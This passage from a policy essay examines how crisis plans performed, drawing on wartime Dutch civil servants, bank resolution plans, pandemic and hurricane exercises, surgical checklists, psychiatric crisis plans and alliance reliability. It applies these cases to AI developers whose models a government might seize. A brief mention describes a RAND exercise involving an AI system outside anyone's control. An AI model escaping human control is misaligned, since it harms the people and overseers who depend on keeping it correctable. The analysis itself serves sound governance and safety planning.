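Few officials knew the instructions when Germany invaded in May 1940. The government had marked them secret and sent them to ministries, provincial heads and the mayors of all 1,054 municipalities. Most mayors first took them out of the drawer after the surrender, according to *De Jodenvervolging werd geen onderwerp van de ambtenarenzuivering* (Bakker, 2020). The most senior civil servants, who ran the ministries after the cabinet fled to London, never discussed the instructions as a group. *Bureaucratisch gedrag in een ministerloos tijdperk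 (1940-1942)* (Koopmans, 1969) found that some considered them useless and one learned only in 1943 that they still applied.

Secrecy caused a more direct failure over forced labor. Before the war, the Netherlands could withdraw support from unemployed men who refused "suitable" jobs in Germany. In September 1939 the minister of social affairs told a senior official that such jobs no longer counted as suitable, but he kept the decision quiet to protect Dutch neutrality, and even the ministry's top civil servant didn't hear of it. In June 1940 that civil servant declared work in Germany suitable again, and the officials who knew about the minister's decision thought it best not to tell him.

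The instructions were also written for the wrong kind of occupier, a military administration that would mostly respect international law and break it now and then. Instead, Hitler appointed a civilian governor, who set out to remake Dutch society. Koopmans says the instructions prohibited railway workers from transporting enemy troops and munitions, but did not mention trains carrying Jews to the transit camp at Westerbork. Bakker rejects this as an excuse, because the article on deportation protected the whole population. He is right about the text, but a railway worker who looked up his own duties would have found a ban on carrying troops and munitions, and would have had to work out for himself that the deportation article also applied to his train.

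Most officials followed the advice to stay. They were supposed to leave when their work helped the enemy more than the public, but they had to judge this for themselves, and the Germans increased their demands gradually. When the occupiers extended compulsory labor to Germany in the spring of 1942, several directors of regional labor offices asked to resign. The ministry told them that a German official could sign any order they objected to, and appealed to them to stay for the good of the country. Most withdrew their resignations, and the system they disapproved of continued without their signatures.

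Some officials resisted more effectively. When the Germans wanted a compulsory work-record book for every worker, the ministry gave the draft to a trusted Dutchman who spent years finding, in Koopmans' words, a problem for every solution. Many mayors also refused to hand over population records. Neither form of resistance required heroism on the scale the mayor of Harlingen had offered in 1914.

In 1943 the exiled government approved a much firmer commentary, which prohibited any help with forced labor or the persecution of Jews. By then officials had already helped to register, round up and transport most of the victims. Koopmans and Bakker both conclude that the commentary had little or no effect.

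A developer can't predict its captors any better than the Dutch cabinet could, but it can avoid the other mistakes by giving each employee a short list of tasks they must not do in their job and making sure they read it before they need it. The duty to stay should end with a specific event, such as an order to train a model to identify people for arrest, because an employee who has to judge whether staying does more good than harm will usually find a reason to stay.

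### Chip machines with a reported off switch

A remote off switch seems to avoid the difficulty of relying on frightened people at a captured site. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is one of its largest customers. According to TechCentral (2024), unnamed sources said in May 2024 that ASML had assured the Dutch government it could remotely disable TSMC's machines if China invaded Taiwan. Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* adds that the Netherlands has also run simulations.

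Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable because they depended on constant contact with suppliers and engineers abroad. Evertiq's *ASML* makes a similar point about the machines, which cost over €200 million each and need many technicians to keep them running. If this is right, the switch may only speed up a shutdown that would happen anyway.

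Nobody has used the switch in an invasion. Public reports don't show whether it works after the attacker has cut the factory's internet connection, whether captured engineers could reverse it, or who would make the decision. A simulation can test how officials communicate without testing any of these. Emergency destruction plans also seemed adequate until the crews of the *Pueblo* and the EP-3 had to carry them out. The switch may still deter an invader who wants the factories, since the invader can't be sure it will fail, but it won't deter one who would accept their destruction.

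The comparison with AI fits data centers better than model weights. A captor can't copy a chip machine like a file, so disabling the machine denies them its use. Disabling a data center would likewise deprive a captor of computing power, but it wouldn't stop them from running a copied model elsewhere.

### Shutting down a system that others need

Zaporizhzhia supplied about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity before the war. Its operators stopped the last working reactor in September 2022, and all six are now in cold shutdown, in which the fuel gives off relatively little heat and the cooling water stays below boiling point. The plant generates no power but still needs electricity to cool its fuel, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026). Shutdown therefore reduced the danger but did not eliminate it. It helped most in June 2023,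 when the destruction of the Kakhovka dam drained the reservoir that supplied the plant's cooling water, because the reactors needed far less water than they would have at full power.

Shutting down an AI model could also cut off those who depend on it, including hospitals and the defending army. If the captors already have a copy, the shutdown hurts only the public. Suppose keeping the model from the captors has a value of 100, and the harm to the public from losing the service is 20. Shutting it down is then worthwhile only if the chance that the captors have no copy is above 20 percent. That chance may be high a week before troops arrive, but it may be close to zero once they have spent an hour inside the building with a cooperative administrator.

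Deciding early is therefore most valuable, but it is also hardest, because the invasion may never come. The *Pueblo*'s crew waited for gunfire before they began destroying most of their secrets, and most people would hesitate to destroy something irreplaceable on a suspicion. Starting with reversible steps could make it easier for a developer to act early. It might first move its customers to servers in a safer place, then withdraw the keys from the threatened site while trustees elsewhere kept a way to restore them. An engineer who knows that service can resume the next morning is more likely to act in time.

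## How contingency plans performed in bank failures, a pandemic and a hurricane

The crew of the *Pueblo* had barely practiced their destruction plan. Bank regulators, health ministries and disaster agencies plan on a much larger scale, with full-time staff and years of preparation. Several have faced emergencies close to the ones they had planned for, and official inquiries recorded who used the plans, who set them aside and why.

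### How a bank's living will works

A bank's *resolution plan*, or living will, describes how the authorities would restructure or close the bank if it failed, without causing a panic or spending taxpayers' money. Governments agreed on an international standard for such plans in 2011, after the financial crisis. *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023), a report by the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, describes the three plans used in Switzerland. The bank writes a recovery plan for rescuing itself and an emergency plan for keeping essential services, such as payments, running in Switzerland. FINMA writes the resolution plan, which covers what happens once the state steps in.

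The main tool for rescuing a very large bank is a *bail-in*, which makes its investors pay. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, financed by 80 of deposits, 12 of special bonds and 8 of shareholders' money, and then loses 10. The authorities wipe out the shareholders and turn the bonds into new shares. The bank can reopen on Monday with assets of 90 and all 80 of its deposits intact, and the former bondholders own the remaining 10.

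A bail-in replaces a bank's lost capital but brings in no cash. If customers are withdrawing deposits faster than the bank can sell assets, it still needs to borrow money.

### Why Switzerland did not use Credit Suisse's plan

Credit Suisse had earned full marks for its resolution planning only months before its rescue, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). But years of scandals and losses had worn down customers' trust. In October 2022 a journalist's tweet set off rumors about the bank, and customers soon withdrew over 100 billion Swiss francs.

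FINMA began drafting a restructuring order that month. In November it rehearsed part of the plan with 70 people from Swiss, American and British authorities, using live data from the bank. By early February it considered the documents 90 percent ready. Withdrawals surged again in mid-March, after several American banks failed. By Sunday, March 19, the order needed only a signature. The order would have added about 73 billion francs of capital, replaced the chair of the board and started the sale or closure of most of the investment bank.

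That evening the government instead announced that Credit Suisse's rival UBS would buy it. Swiss authorities had also considered nationalizing the bank or letting it go bankrupt. FINMA says it preferred the sale partly because customers already trusted UBS and might not have trusted a restructured Credit Suisse. It adds that nobody had ever carried out a bail-in of that size, and that markets were nervous. FINMA also reasoned that the bonds could still absorb losses if the sale failed, whereas a failed restructuring would have left only bankruptcy. BusinessLIVE (2023) reports that the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, was unwilling to let Switzerland experiment by becoming the first country to close a global bank.

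FINMA had also built the plan mainly for a bank that was losing capital, while Credit Suisse was running out of cash. A restructuring would have needed huge central bank loans backed by a government guarantee, which Swiss law did not provide for. According to the Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), an international body had recommended such a guarantee in 2016, and FINMA and the central bank wanted it by 2018 at the latest. The cabinet did not settle even its main features until spring 2022. Officials had been working on a draft, so the cabinet could bring the guarantee into force by emergency decree on March 16, 2023. The sale to UBS also relied on it.

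The people who had to choose among the options learned about them very late. Keller-Sutter took over the finance ministry at the start of 2023 with no real handover of the file, and her predecessor had told her the bank's situation was stable. For months the cabinet received only spoken briefings, because the previous minister feared leaks. Officials had been estimating what each option might cost since January, but the cabinet did not hear the estimates until March 18, the day before it had to decide. The wartime Dutch government had made a similar mistake with its secret instructions. A government that keeps its plan for an AI developer secret should still brief every minister who might have to approve it, and each minister's successor.

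### Whether the plan failed

The case for the plan comes largely from the people who designed the system. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together the world's main financial authorities, wrote the international standard, and its *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) concludes that the system is sound because it gave Swiss leaders a workable alternative to the sale. The FSB has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it has good evidence. Foreign regulators confirmed that they were ready to support the restructuring, and the November rehearsal had shown that Credit Suisse could produce the necessary figures quickly.

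Critics reply that a plan is of little use if no government dares to carry it out. FINMA's plan was meant to avoid a public rescue, yet the Swiss state and central bank made 257 billion francs available in loans and guarantees. The federal budget lost nothing, because UBS gave up the guarantees that August. The plan also had an unresolved legal problem. Staff of the US securities regulator told the FSB that turning bonds held by Americans into shares would have raised problems under American law, which could have continued after the bank reopened.

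FINMA suggests that the plan also helped by giving Credit Suisse's directors a strong reason to accept a low offer, since they knew that the restructuring order would wipe out their shareholders. On the Sunday morning, officials told the chairman that they would have to liquidate the bank if there was no deal. This was the kind of threat Schelling described, and the finished documents made it believable. But the threat may have been less firm than it looked. FINMA maintains that it would have ordered the restructuring if the talks had failed. After 79 hearings, however, the parliamentary committee could not establish what the authorities would have done and found no sign that they had agreed on a Plan B.

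The plan succeeded as preparation but failed as a commitment, because it gave the Swiss government another option without obliging the government to use it. Ministers instead used emergency powers to arrange a sale in four days, and they suspended the right of both banks' shareholders to vote on it. That flexibility may have served the country well, since the committee judged the sale appropriate. But large investors whom the FSB interviewed had expected a bail-in, and they have less reason to expect one next time. An AI developer would be in the same position as those investors if it relied on a handover plan that a government had adopted for its own convenience.

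### One day's notice at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, had $209 billion in assets but had grown so fast that it filed its first resolution plan only in December 2022. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits and takes over failed banks, was still reviewing the plan when the bank collapsed on March 10, 2023. Signature Bank, which failed two days later, was not yet required to file one.

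The FDIC had expected up to 90 days for final preparations before a large regional bank failed. It got one day for Silicon Valley Bank and two for Signature, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024). Customers withdrew over $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on March 9 and were about to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. The FDIC had placed the bank on its watch list almost a year earlier, but the bank never entered the stage of closer monitoring in which officials would have begun detailed preparations.

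At first the FDIC protected only insured deposits, which are those up to $250,000. Officials feared runs on other banks, so by Sunday evening they had used a legal exception for threats to the whole financial system to protect every depositor at both banks. The FDIC moved each bank's business to a *bridge bank*, a temporary bank that it runs until it finds a buyer. Shareholders lost their investment. The FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured deposits cost $15.8 billion, which other banks had to cover.

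Official reviews disagree about how ready the FDIC was. The FSB says the FDIC set up the bridge banks quickly because of years of planning and staff exercises. The inspector general found that the FDIC had too few people, incomplete procedures, and not enough training or exercises across its divisions. Both findings can be right, because staff knew how to run a bridge bank in general but knew too little about these particular banks. According to Compliance Week, Silicon Valley Bank could not fill a *data room*, the online collection of documents that buyers need to inspect, which slowed the sale. The FDIC took 16 days to find a buyer for the bank's deposits and loans, and kept about $90 billion of securities and other assets to sell later. The bank had also not tested in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve, and it struggled to arrange a loan when it needed one.

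When the British subsidiary began to fail, the Bank of England had even less planning specific to it. But the Bank had standard documents for every strategy, which staff who had never dealt with the subsidiary could use. The Bank's preferred strategy was an ordinary insolvency, because the subsidiary was small. Over the weekend officials also prepared a sale, and on Monday they transferred the company to HSBC for £1.

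Regulators have since drawn opposite lessons about scenarios. FINMA wants regular exercises and resolution plans that cover more kinds of crisis, including very fast runs. The FDIC decided in April 2025 to stop requiring banks to write long analyses of hypothetical failures or to build their plans around a bridge bank. Hill (2025), who then led the FDIC, explains in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* that the agency would rather sell a failed bank over a weekend because a bridge bank loses deposits and value. He would rather test what banks can do than collect documents. For example, a list of key employees in a filed plan matters less to him than whether the bank can produce a correct list on the day it fails.

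Hill's example applies to AI developers, whose staff and systems change much faster than a bank's. An official could ask a developer, without warning, to name everyone who can stop a model, and time the answer. Such tests don't replace scenarios, though. A list of engineers is of little use if nobody has considered that an order might exclude half of them for being foreign, as the June order to Anthropic did.

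### Planning for the wrong pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, found in its first report in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Planners expected a new flu to spread whatever anyone did, so they concentrated on treating the sick and managing large numbers of deaths. They had done little to prepare for mass testing, large-scale contact tracing, quarantine or lockdowns, and the government all but abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

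It was reasonable to prepare for flu, a likely threat, but a mistake to prepare for little else. A small exercise in 2016, called Alice, had even simulated an outbreak of the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome, and participants raised the need to plan for quarantine and contact tracing. A much bigger flu exercise that year, Cygnus, produced 22 recommendations, but officials had completed only eight by June 2020. The government had reassigned some of the responsible staff to plan for leaving the European Union without a deal.

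American officials rehearsed a scenario closer to what followed. In 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise with other federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. In the scenario, travelers brought a new flu from China to the United States, where it infected 110 million people and killed 586,000. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge, where the money would come from and how to get enough masks and other supplies. A draft report described these problems in October 2019, and the real pandemic exposed them again a few months later. In March 2020 the White House moved the lead role from the health department to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

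The Crimson Contagion exercise revealed confusion and shortages that later occurred in the pandemic, but it was held too late for anyone to fix much. A drill can only identify problems, so a developer should set aside money and staff to fix them before it holds one.

Preparedness scores were a poor guide to how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic. The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their readiness for outbreaks, ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second in 2019, and both then had high death rates. In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries in *The Lancet* and found that preparedness scores did not help explain which countries had more infections, or a higher share of deaths among the infected. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and each other.

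However, the data are open to dispute. Countries that score well tend to have older populations, who were more likely to die of Covid-19, and better laboratories and records, so they counted a larger share of their deaths. In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues, in *BMJ Global Health*, adjusted for age and used *excess deaths*, the number above what earlier years would predict, which includes deaths that nobody attributed to Covid-19. On this measure, better-prepared countries had lower mortality. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, but their adjustments are sensible. Neither study can separate the effect of a plan from the other advantages of well-prepared countries, such as wealth. The safest conclusion is that a high score doesn't guarantee a good response, so we should be cautious about grading AI developers on the quality of their documents.

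### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004 about 300 officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, for a FEMA-funded exercise to plan for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, a slow hurricane pushed water over the levees and flooded New Orleans, over a million people fled, and many others were stranded on roofs and in shelters. Most of this happened when Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005. The main physical difference was that many levees and floodwalls broke, whereas in the scenario water flowed over them.

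The planners also expected more than 60,000 deaths. Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people, partly because far more residents left before the storm than the planners had assumed. Planners can describe the problems of a disaster well in an exercise and still badly misjudge its scale.

Planning was uneven when Katrina struck. Officials had a draft plan by January 2005, and its sections on search and rescue and temporary medical care were advanced enough for rescuers and health workers to use. Boat crews took people to high ground, as the planners had intended, and others then moved them to medical sites. The plans for transporting people out of the flooded city were much less complete. FEMA had postponed follow-up meetings in the fall of 2004 because it lacked money, and work on transport didn't resume until the summer of 2005.

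Another gap was evacuating residents without cars before a storm. In April 2005, a revised state plan gave that job to Louisiana's transportation department. The department's secretary signed the plan, but a Senate investigation found that he had done nothing to prepare. The registry of AI response plans that Mengesha proposes could also look complete when organizations are unprepared, unless someone checks that each one has the staff and equipment to do what it has promised.

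### Crisis exercises for AI

Published exercises about AI have mostly dealt with international rivalry and loss of control. In the game Intelligence Rising, players lead governments and technology companies as AI becomes more capable. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 games that facilitators ran over four years. Races between players made the world less stable, companies' interests clashed with their governments' interests, and players often reached international agreements that were hard to sustain. Sudden crises could change the course of a game.

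RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) describes an exercise in which participants played senior US national-security officials during cyberattacks on American infrastructure. They did not know at first whether a foreign government, a terrorist group or an AI system outside anyone's control was responsible, and the right response depended heavily on the answer. A developer's staff would face a similar difficulty if an order to hand over a model arrived during a cyberattack, since the order might be part of the attack.

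Such exercises are better at showing where people are confused than at predicting what they will do, because players know that nobody will die, they have no voters or shareholders, and the designers choose the available options. The November rehearsal for Credit Suisse used real officials and real data but had the same limit. It showed that the bank could value its assets in time, but not whether ministers would approve the restructuring, because no minister had to decide anything. A useful exercise for a crisis safety plan would give the developer's actual lawyers and engineers a realistic government order, and make an official with the authority to suspend a safeguard decide whether to do so.

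### Five ways a plan can fail

The failures in these cases fall into five groups, which call for different remedies.

| What went wrong | Example | Remedy for a crisis safety plan |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scenario | British planners prepared for flu, and FINMA for a loss of capital | Prepare tasks that many crises require, such as stopping a model or replacing absent staff |
| No authority to act | Swiss law had no guarantee for emergency loans to a failing bank | Draft the missing law or order in advance and get legislators to pass it |
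| No resources | FEMA postponed work on Hurricane Pam for lack of money | Fund each task before calling it complete |
| No rehearsal | Silicon Valley Bank had not tested its emergency borrowing | Hold unannounced drills and repeat any that fail |
| Leaders chose another course | Swiss ministers arranged a sale to UBS | Involve the likely decision-makers, or limit their choices by statute |

Developers can do much on their own about wrong scenarios, missing resources and lack of rehearsal, but they need a legislature's help with missing authority. Leaders who choose another course are the hardest to plan for, because they may have good reasons, and because if a government takes over a developer, the government will probably make that choice.

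Planners can reduce the damage by making each part of a plan useful on its own. The Swiss government rejected the restructuring but used the loan guarantee officials had drafted and their contacts among foreign regulators. Rescuers in New Orleans used the Hurricane Pam search plan without waiting for the transport plan. An AI developer could likewise keep a current package of safety records, a tested way to restart monitoring on unfamiliar servers, and a list of the people who know how to do it. Officials might want all three even if they refused to follow the rest of the developer's plan.

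## Trials and statistics: which plans work and which promises are kept

An inquiry into a bank failure can explain why officials set a plan aside, but it can't show how the crisis would have gone without the plan. Researchers can test a plan's effect by giving it to some people at random and not to others, as they have done for hospital emergencies and psychiatric crises. They can't assign treaties at random, so they have instead counted how often governments kept their promises to other states. No trial or count covers AI developers facing a takeover, so planners have to rely on evidence from these other settings.

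### Checklists for surgical emergencies

Hearts stop on the operating table fairly often in large hospitals, but any one nurse or anesthetist rarely sees it happen and may have to recall many steps under severe stress. *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga, Bader, Wong and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a written list helps. Seventeen operating-room teams from three Boston-area hospitals went through simulated emergencies such as massive bleeding and severe allergic reactions. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of the emergencies with checklists at hand and the other half from memory. Physicians watched the recordings and scored the teams on 47 key steps.

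Teams missed 6 percent of the steps with the checklists and 23 percent without them. Every team did better with the lists, so the difference didn't come from giving them to the best teams. Other simulator trials found similar gains. In one set in a surgical ward, staff missed 10 percent of critical steps with a list and 33 percent without one, according to *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*.

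The gains may be smaller outside the simulator. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* describes a trial of staged emergencies in primary-care clinics, with staff working in their own rooms. The checklists had no significant effect. Staff used the adrenaline injector incorrectly in 76 percent of attempts, and a checklist line telling them to give adrenaline would not prevent that mistake.

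The surgical researchers Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues (2024) report in *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery* that even in the simulator, some people started with the checklist but put it down during the crisis. Others asked who should read it aloud, and whether to pick it up at the first sign of trouble or only when they had run out of ideas. The researchers also surveyed staff at two American hospital sites six to nine months after the sites put the checklists in their operating rooms. Of the 19 percent who answered, 83 percent knew about the checklists, but only 17 percent had been involved in a case where someone used one. Those who answered were probably the more interested staff.

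Writing the lists had some value even where nobody used them. While adapting its lists, one hospital noticed that it had no quick way to summon people and equipment together, so it set up a single emergency page for both. A hospital in a poorer country used the lists to argue for drugs and equipment it lacked.

The same project also shows that staff can complete a checklist item without changing what they do. One item on a checklist for an operation to drain fluid from the brain was a discussion about keeping the number of people in the room low, which reduces infections. The share of teams that had the discussion rose from 6 to 25 percent, but the number of people in the room stayed the same. Anyone who audits an AI developer's drill should therefore check that the monitoring is running instead of relying on a ticked box.

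Checklists will help a developer most with tasks that its staff already know how to do and agree should be done, such as checking the signature on an order, saving the logs before a transfer, and confirming afterward that the alarms still work. A checklist won't settle whether the staff should obey the order.

### Crisis plans that a doctor can override

Psychiatry is a closer match than surgery, because a developer may face a government that wants something different, whereas surgical teams face an emergency together. In England, doctors can detain and treat a person with a severe mental illness without their consent. While the patient is well, they and the staff can agree on a *joint crisis plan*, which sets out the care the patient wants if they become too ill to say so. The staff can still override it.

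Three randomized trials have measured whether people with such plans undergo less compulsory admission or treatment.

| Trial | People | With a plan | Without a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern England, 2004 | 160 | 13% | 27% |
| Four English health trusts, 2013 (CRIMSON) | 569 | 18% | 20% |
| Lyon, Paris and Marseille, 2022 | 394 | 27% | 40% |

In the first trial, *Effect of joint crisis plans on use of compulsory treatment in psychiatry* (Henderson, Flood and colleagues, 2004), a project worker from outside the treatment team led the negotiation. The patient first met the project worker and, if possible, the staff member who coordinated the patient's care. At a second meeting, everyone discussed what to do in a crisis, and the patient could bring a friend or advocate. The patient alone chose the plan's final wording.

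Compulsory treatment fell by about half over 15 months, from 21 people out of 80 to 10 out of 80. But compulsory treatment was a secondary outcome. Of the trial's two main outcomes, hospital admissions fell by an amount that could have been chance, and time in hospital showed no clear difference. Only 36 percent of eligible patients agreed to take part. Some who declined said that nobody would take notice of a plan.

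The much larger CRIMSON trial found no significant effect on its main outcome, compulsory admission (Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues, 2013, *Clinical outcomes of Joint Crisis Plans to reduce compulsory treatment*). The margin of error runs from a 42 percent reduction in the odds of compulsory admission to a 39 percent increase. The first trial's figures imply a reduction of about 60 percent, so CRIMSON rules out a benefit that large in the clinics it studied, but not a moderate one.

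### Why the larger trial found so little

In CRIMSON, 221 of the 285 patients who were supposed to complete a plan did so, according to *Informed, advance refusals of treatment by people with severe mental illness* (Henderson, Farrelly and colleagues, 2017). The weakness was in how staff treated the process. Thornicroft and colleagues found evidence that some sites had not fully carried it out, and had made it part of routine review meetings that took little account of patients' preferences.

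*Advance decision-making in mental health* attributes the difference between the two English trials mainly to how engaged clinicians were. In the first, a senior nurse most teams already knew ran the meetings, and most clinicians took part in the decisions. In CRIMSON, the people running the meetings were less senior, and the teams didn't know them. Patients in studies reviewed by *Supported decision‐making interventions in mental healthcare* described a psychiatrist who kept his back turned while a visitor spoke, and another who refused to let her into the meeting. In one program, 350 health professionals attended the training, none of them psychiatrists.

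This explanation is plausible, but researchers arrived at it after seeing the results. Small trials also tend to exaggerate benefits, so some of the first trial's success may have been luck. However, an older trial is consistent with the engagement theory. Its patients wrote statements of their wishes in hospital without their outpatient clinicians, and *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* suggests this may have made the statements less effective.

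In the French trial, *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022) offered patients a different kind of help, from peer workers who have experienced mental illness themselves and are trained to support others. They reasoned that doctors and nurses may put pressure on patients without noticing. A peer worker could help the patient draft the plan and go with them to share it with the psychiatrist.

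The compulsory admission rate was 13 percentage points lower in the group offered a peer worker than in the comparison group, but few plans were used. Of the 196 people in the first group, 107 completed a plan, 29 used one in a crisis, and staff followed 22 of those. At the comparison group's rate, about 25 more people would have had a compulsory admission, so the plans that staff followed wouldn't account for the whole difference even if each had prevented one. Some of the benefit may have come from the peer workers' company, or from patients recognizing a relapse sooner, but the trial can't separate these effects because the comparison group wasn't offered a peer worker.

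Reviews that combine trials are moderately favorable. Tinland and colleagues cite a review of five trials that found a 25 percent reduction in the risk of compulsory admission, and *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites another that found a 23 percent reduction. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* reports only a weak link across six trials, though those trials covered shared decision-making more broadly. The plans probably help somewhat when the people who could override them have helped write them.

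England and Wales have since turned part of this into law. A new Mental Health Act received Royal Assent on December 18, 2025, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). One section, *Help and information for patients*, requires health bodies to arrange help for people who want to make an advance choice document. That should produce more documents, but CRIMSON patients already had documents that, in many cases, their psychiatrists didn't pay attention to.

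### How far a company resembles a patient

In both cases the weaker party writes down its wishes beforehand, and a more powerful institution decides whether there is a crisis and whether to respect those wishes during it. If the parallel holds, a developer should negotiate its plan with the officials who would sign and carry out an order, and should choose someone they already trust to lead the talks, such as a retired general or a former agency lawyer. A plan that the company's policy team writes alone and posts online would be more like the hospital statements that patients wrote without their clinicians.

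But a psychiatrist is supposed to act in the patient's interest and usually loses little by following the plan. A defense secretary who wants a model without usage limits has no such duty to the developer. Patients also have a much stronger moral claim to decide what happens to their own bodies than a company has to control a product that could harm millions of people, and officials will sometimes be right to override the company's wishes.

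The trials' main measure, how many people avoided compulsion, is also narrower than what a crisis safety plan would need to achieve. In the 2004 trial, detained patients who had a plan spent an average of 114 days in detention, about as long as the 117 days for those without one. By analogy, negotiating a plan might make a confrontation less likely without making a takeover any gentler if it came. That would help a developer that wants to avoid a seizure, but it gives little reason to expect that a handover plan would keep safeguards running afterward.

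### How often states keep promises to their allies

A handover also depends on the government keeping its side of the deal when no court can force it to. Military alliances give a rough base rate for how often governments keep such promises. Once an ally is at war, a state that promised to defend it has to decide whether to risk its own soldiers.

To measure how often allies keep their promises, researchers go through a list of wars, identify the allies whose promises each war activated, and check what those allies did. Studies in the 1980s concluded that states honored only about a quarter of their alliances. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Leeds, Long and Mitchell examined what the treaties required and found that many covered only certain enemies or regions, or did not oblige the ally to fight at all. When they counted only promises that a war had activated, they found that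 states kept 74.5 percent of them from 1816 to 1944.

The political scientists Berkemeier and Fuhrmann later extended the count to 2003 and got 50 percent, or 41 percent for defense pacts alone. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for Norway's defense research establishment, explains why the same basic method produced such a different answer. Storm's figures imply that states honored about 36 of the 59 defense commitments tested before 1945, or 61 percent, but only 6 of the 43 tested afterward, or 14 percent.

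Some of the gap comes from which promises researchers count. The 74.5 percent includes nonaggression pacts, which a state can keep by doing nothing. Defense pacts are harder to keep and bring the average down.

Coding rules explain more of it. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as having joined a war if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 in battle. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, the United States sent warships and escorted supply convoys, but by this rule it broke its promise because it didn't fight. The treaty required it only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes." In 1969 El Salvador and Honduras fought a war, and the United States had promised to defend both. It could not have kept both promises, yet the war accounts for two of the five recorded tests of US promises since 1945, all of which count as failures.

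Selection matters too, because attackers don't choose which alliances to challenge at random. Suppose 80 of 100 alliances would hold and 20 would collapse, and attackers who can roughly tell them apart challenge 4 of the strong ones and 10 of the weak ones. A researcher would report that alliances kept their promises in 4 of 14 tests, or 29 percent, although 80 percent of all the alliances would have held. Storm calculates that wars tested 53 percent of the defense alliances active before 1945 but only 19 percent of those active afterward. The data leave out the only time NATO has invoked its mutual defense clause, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because the attacker was not a state.

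Selection can also make an ally look more reliable than it is. The political scientists Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies may look like better partners because many of them are in peaceful regions, where nobody tests their promises. Similarly, an AI developer could have a perfect record of keeping a promised safeguard for years if no government had wanted it removed.

The newest estimate falls between the older ones. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, updated the data and found that states honored about two-thirds of the alliances invoked in wars over two centuries. They also found lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases drive that result. The decline is therefore weak evidence that governments have become less trustworthy.

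Two-thirds is a fairly high rate for promises that could mean going to war. But allies choose each other, usually share an enemy and often need each other again, so the rate would probably be lower for a government's promises to a developer it had taken over.

The reasons states break promises may apply to AI agreements better than the rate at which they break them. Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) finds that states tend to break their word when they lose little by it or when circumstances have changed since they signed. AI changes much faster than the balance of power between states, and AI companies have revised several of their own pledges within a few years. A developer and an agency could reduce this problem by renewing their agreement every year, so that neither has to honor terms written for an obsolete model.

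### Leaving the gold standard and coming back

A war can also change circumstances so much that no government would keep its promise as written. Under the gold standard, a government promised to exchange its currency for gold at a fixed price, which reassured lenders that it would not print money to shrink its debts. But in a major war, governments needed to spend more than they could raise in taxes, and the promise limited how much money they could print to cover the difference.

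The economists Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland argue in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995) that countries on the gold standard in effect followed a rule with an escape clause. They could stop exchanging their currency for gold in an emergency such as a war, as long as they later resumed at the old price. Kydland had helped to show in 1977 why governments abandon good plans, and the escape clause gave them a way to keep one through an emergency. Lenders who believed that the old price would return would keep lending during the suspension, when the government most needed their money.

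Britain stopped exchanging notes for gold in 1797, during its wars with France, and resumed at the old price in 1821. The United States did the same at the end of 1861, early in the Civil War, and resumed at the old price in 1879. Both countries kept the promise, Britain six years after the fighting ended and the United States fourteen years after.

The First World War strained the arrangement much further. Britain returned to gold at the old price in 1925, which made its exports expensive and added to unemployment, and left for good in 1931. France returned with the franc at about a fifth of its prewar value. The escape clause worked best when returning was economically tolerable and lenders had enough political influence to insist on a return.

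Bordo and Kydland interpret history rather than run a statistical test. Britain and the United States might have returned to gold for other reasons, and many poorer countries left it and stayed off. Still, the British and American cases show that a suspension lasting years need not be permanent, even after a long war.

A restored AI safeguard is harder to verify than a restored gold price. Anyone could check whether the Bank of England was exchanging its notes for gold at the old price, but officials could switch a filter back on in a weaker form and announce that they had restored it. An escape clause for a safeguard should therefore name a test that the model passed before the suspension and must pass again, run by an outside evaluator. The clause should never cover the release of weights, because nobody can undo it.

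### Three letters to the Bank of England

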